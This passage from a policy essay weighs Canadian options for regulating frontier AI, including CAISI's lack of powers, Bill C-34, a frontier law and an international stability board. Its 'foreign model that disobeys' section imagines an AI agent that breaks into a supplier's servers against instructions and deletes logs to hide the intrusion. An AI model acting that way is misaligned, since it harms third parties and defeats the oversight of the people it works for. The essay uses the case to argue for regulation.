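One argument for leaving CAISI as it is comes from the record of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same initials. OpenAI says it has worked with the American centre for more than a year, including on tests of whether its models have dangerous cyber or chemical and biological capabilities. The centre also helped it look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. OpenAI has an interest in praising voluntary arrangements, but it is plausible that engineers would speak more freely about weaknesses to people who cannot fine their employer. An institute without powers can also start work quickly. The Canadian institute had research under way within a year, whereas AIDA spent two and a half years in Parliament and never took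 effect.

A company can refuse CAISI access to its models or withdraw it later. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, eight leading developers agreed to let the UK institute check their models before launch, but the institute then had difficulty getting access, Hemmadi reported. Canada may have less leverage than Britain, because the leading companies want institutes to work together so that they do not have to submit to every one. CAISI could then end up relying on tests that others had designed and run. Access to a model for cyber defence can also depend on the company. According to the Senate of Canada, a senator asked Solomon whether he had talked to the AI company Anthropic about including Canada in its Glasswing programme, so that federal agencies could test their own cybersecurity. Solomon reported only "very productive discussions".

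The OpenAI case is poor evidence that CAISI can get what it needs by asking, because the company opened its protocols after eight deaths, widespread publicity and threats of legislation. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) quotes David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, as concluding that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Taylor Owen of McGill University, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves, arguing that "regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it."

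Giving CAISI the power to fine companies or block releases would turn it into a regulator and might make companies somewhat less candid with it. A narrower law could require developers to answer its questions and let it test their most capable models, while leaving orders and penalties to another body. Companies might still be guarded, but CAISI would no longer have to wait for a tragedy to get access.

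## The arguments over a new AI law and an international body

A law that required developers to answer CAISI's questions would be far narrower than AIDA, though calls for an "AI law" can be mistaken for calls to bring AIDA back. A general AI law would cover even systems such as a program that ranks job applicants, while a frontier AI law would apply only to companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It would require these companies to test each model for dangerous abilities and behaviour and to report serious incidents, and it could set conditions on release.

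In 2025, California passed a law on frontier AI models, covering those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million, which must publish their safety plans. Developers must generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not require independent testing before release, so a Canadian version could be stricter and still apply to only a handful of companies.

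AIDA's 2023 amendments helped blur the distinction between rules for general-purpose models and rules for hiring and credit tools by putting both in the same bill. Parliament could pass either kind of law without the other.

### A foreign model that disobeys

Suppose an engineering firm in Winnipeg rents an AI agent from a developer in California and asks it to fix faults in a test copy of some software. The developer has instructed the agent never to enter systems without permission. The agent finds a password, breaks into a supplier's servers and deletes the logs that would have revealed the intrusion.

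In September 2026, 20 governments, including Canada's, said that capable AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Canadian law would cover only parts of this case. If the servers held customers' personal information and the break-in put those customers at real risk of significant harm, PIPEDA would require the supplier, as the victim of the break-in, to notify them and the Privacy Commissioner. The Criminal Code forbids fraudulent, unauthorised use of a computer, but a model is not a person and nobody at either company intended the intrusion. The supplier could sue for negligence if it worked out what had happened and could show that somebody had been careless.

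Bill C-34 would add little, because a coding agent that businesses rent may not count as a chatbot service, and the bill's list of harmful chatbot behaviour does not include breaking into computers. CAISI could ask the developer whether the model had done so elsewhere, but the developer could decline to answer.

AIDA would have done more. It covered international trade, so it would presumably have applied to a foreign company that offered its model in Canada. The 2023 amendments would then have required an outside check before release, and the Winnipeg firm would have had to shut the agent down if it found serious harm.

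AIDA counted only harm to individuals, so damage by an AI agent to a supplier's servers might not have qualified. Its rules for general-purpose models also did not apply until a company offered a model to others, although a developer might first see this behaviour in its own laboratory. A frontier law could require the developer to test for such behaviour, report it even if nobody was hurt, and limit the agent's access until the problem was fixed. It would not help a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool, who would need the general statute.

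### How the debate changed in September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Solomon responded the next day that such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). For the regulatory solution, he pointed to privacy legislation and its new regulator.

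That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 16 September, at a conference in Montreal, Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". When asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied only, "We take all the risks seriously."

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, was on the same panel and was much more skeptical of the warnings. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him as calling estimates of the risk of extinction a "gut vibe check" and misleading to the public. He also objected to Amodei's request that the US government loosen antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. Gomez saw it as an attempt by a few Silicon Valley firms to "pull up the ladder behind them", and he wanted a process with more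 participants, based on what the technology can do today.

Gomez is right that nobody measured the 10% chance of extinction. But a regulator can ask for incident reports without such a figure, and the documented break-ins are a better reason to do so than any estimate. His worry about a cartel also supports public rules, because someone other than a few companies would have to set the safety standard for everyone.

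Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks AI poses a real danger that rules alone will not contain. He told a meeting at the United Nations that serious risk arises when a system has a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act. He said it is "almost certain" that some systems will get through human defences if abilities keep growing and nobody solves the problem of unintended goals. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report, also gives his view that safety cannot be reduced to cybersecurity, monitoring or rules on releasing models.

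The Conservatives and the digital rights group OpenMedia have called for Bill C-34 to have a narrower definition of hatred and a more independent regulator, but these changes would not affect frontier models. On 2 October, Carney appointed Bengio to a new AI advisory council, whose subjects include competitiveness, AI uptake, digital infrastructure and research (Hemmadi, 2026, *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*). Between October and early December, neither Carney nor Solomon appears to have promised a law on frontier AI.

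### Do existing and targeted laws cover the harms?

Solomon promised in Vancouver in November that the proposed digital regulator would have "teeth", and he argued that Canada already regulates AI. That argument against a general statute is reasonable but not conclusive, because the existing laws do little for a job applicant who never suspects bias.

This argument against a frontier law is weak, as Solomon's own answer in Vancouver suggests. He described the "alignment problem", in which a model "goes rogue and does something else", as a real concern. Jäger reports that the domestic legislation Solomon offered in response would let people delete their data, take down deepfakes and stop surveillance pricing. None of these measures would require developers to check whether their models follow instructions.

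A defender of the government could reply that the cabinet can add new kinds of harmful behaviour to Bill C-34 by regulation. That would help with some chatbots, but the Winnipeg firm's agent might still fall outside the bill.

### Would a new law drive away investment?

Large companies made this argument against AIDA, and Solomon shares some of their concern. There is evidence that broad technology laws can reduce the number of products on offer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, before and after the European Union's data protection law took effect. It found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new apps then fell by half.

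Those are large effects, but they come from a privacy law that applied to almost every app developer, however small. A general AI statute could have similar effects if it required paperwork from every small firm that used AI. If the finding holds in Canada, it is also an argument against strict privacy law, which the government supports.

A frontier law would apply to almost no Canadian companies. Its main economic risk is that a foreign developer might delay a model's release in Canada, leaving Canadian businesses with older tools than their competitors. Canada could reduce that risk by closely matching its tests to those that developers already run for other governments. Gomez's fear that big companies will write rules to suit themselves is a further reason to set the threshold high enough to exclude smaller developers.

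Public opinion gives the government some room to regulate AI. In an online Leger poll of about 1,500 Canadian adults in August 2025, 85% agreed that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. That statement is easy to agree with, partly because it mentions no costs, and the result doesn't show whether people want a general statute, a frontier law or something like Bill C-34.

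### Can Canada bind foreign developers?

Solomon's objection to Canada acting alone has a real basis, because no Canadian law can stop a company in California from training a model there.

Canada can set conditions on what foreign companies sell to Canadians, and the government accepts this in other areas. Bill C-34 would apply to chatbots available to the public in Canada, wherever their makers are based. The European Union's AI Act likewise requires developers, including those based elsewhere, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents if they offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe.

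Canada has far fewer customers than Europe, so threatening to shut AI developers out of its market would be less effective. It would also struggle to control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without buying anything from the developer. Keeping a dangerous model off the Canadian market would not protect Canadians from an attack that began abroad. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

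A Canadian frontier law could not prevent a catastrophe on its own, but it could give Canadian officials a legal right, which they lack in the Winnipeg case, to learn what a developer knows about a model that Canadian firms and hospitals use every day.

### The threat of American retaliation

US President Donald Trump has shown he will punish Canada for rules that cost American technology companies money. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and the Carney government dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, so it is more vulnerable to such threats than almost any other country.

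In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same month he gathered technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He would probably see a Canadian law that held back an American model as an attack on an American company.

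The government has nevertheless accepted this risk with Bills C-34 and C-36, which it tabled a year after giving up the tax and which could both bring large fines for American companies. A frontier law would collect no revenue, and if it copied duties that California already imposes, Washington would find it harder to call the law discriminatory.

The trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico would also limit what a Canadian AI law could require. As signed, it forbids a country to demand access to a program's source code as a condition of its sale, except for a regulator's specific investigation or examination. Requiring tests that question a model and observe its behaviour would be safer than a blanket demand for source code, because such tests would not obviously need it. Trump might still retaliate, and that risk is the strongest practical reason for Canada to act with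 other countries.

### Should international rules come first?

Carney has focused on an international body. In September he told Bloomberg that a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

Carney knows the model well, having chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries created the board in 2009 after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, looks for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates standards and checks whether its members have adopted them. It cannot fine a bank or compel a government to act. For example, it publishes an annual list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, but national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

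Solomon has described the proposed Technology Stability Board as a way for countries to cooperate on testing, evaluating and releasing models and on reporting incidents. He said in September that the board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This goes beyond the role of the body the proposal is based on, the Financial Stability Board, which does not inspect individual banks or approve their products. Neither Carney nor Solomon seems to have explained who would do the testing or what would happen if a model failed.

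The comparison with finance also weakens the case for waiting. The Financial Stability Board gets results because its members have regulators with legal powers at home. If a Technology Stability Board advised its members to hold back a dangerous model, Canada would have no frontier law that let it do so. Canada would need such powers for its own board to work, and it could draft them now. A short law could let the Canadian regulator accept tests done by Britain's institute or by the new board, which would avoid the duplication that worries Solomon.

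### How other governments have responded

Some foreign leaders have been friendly to Carney's idea of an international body. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe would "team up" with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and early warning. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that no country could tackle AI safety alone and that AI might eventually need safety rules like those for aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The 20-country statement that Carney signed with the leaders of Germany, Norway, South Africa and others urged UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. That is close to Carney's idea, but the statement does not commit any country to joining such an institution.

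France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, was more suspicious and said calls to slow AI down served American AI companies' interests. The United States matters more because so many leading developers are there. A board without the United States could still pool research and agree on conditions for its members' own markets, but it might depend on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models.

Carney also raised AI with Chinese President Xi Jinping on 17 November and proposed methods of monitoring AI and shared lessons from incidents. The Canadian account of the meeting includes no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reports that Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" the next day at the Asia-Pacific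 summit in Shenzhen.

Other leaders have since proposed their own plans. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

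The compact would rest on four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. His announcement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not mention Carney's board.

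The two plans could work together, with the compact setting out what governments expect of developers and the board checking whether developers comply. They could also compete for the same ministers' time. Britain is in a stronger position than Canada because it will run the G20 next year and its institute has more experience testing frontier models.

Solomon has been modest about Canada's role. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic measures such as the chatbot rules. By 3 December he was more insistent, saying that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). No other government appears to have committed to joining.

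### Paying for safer AI

The government is also backing a technical solution. On 16 September Canada and Germany announced money for LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. The official figure, in the announcement by LawZero (2026), is up to $300 million from the two countries together, so LawZero may receive less. Solomon put Canada's share at $150 million, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Jäger gave $150 million as the joint total, probably mistaking Canada's share for the whole.

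Even so, Canada's share could exceed everything that the government has committed to CAISI.

LawZero calls its approach Scientist AI. Most companies are building agents that pursue goals, but Bengio wants a system that has no goals of its own and only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Engineers could use it to supervise an agent. Before the Winnipeg firm's agent used the password it had found, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and other software would block the step if that probability was too high.

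The idea is promising but unproven on the most advanced AI systems. The supervising system has to interpret the agent's plans well enough to detect a harmful one, which becomes harder as agents become more capable. It also has to be cheap and fast enough for companies to run alongside their products. Even if it works, a developer racing its competitors could choose not to use it, and no Canadian law would require the developer to use it or an equally safe alternative.
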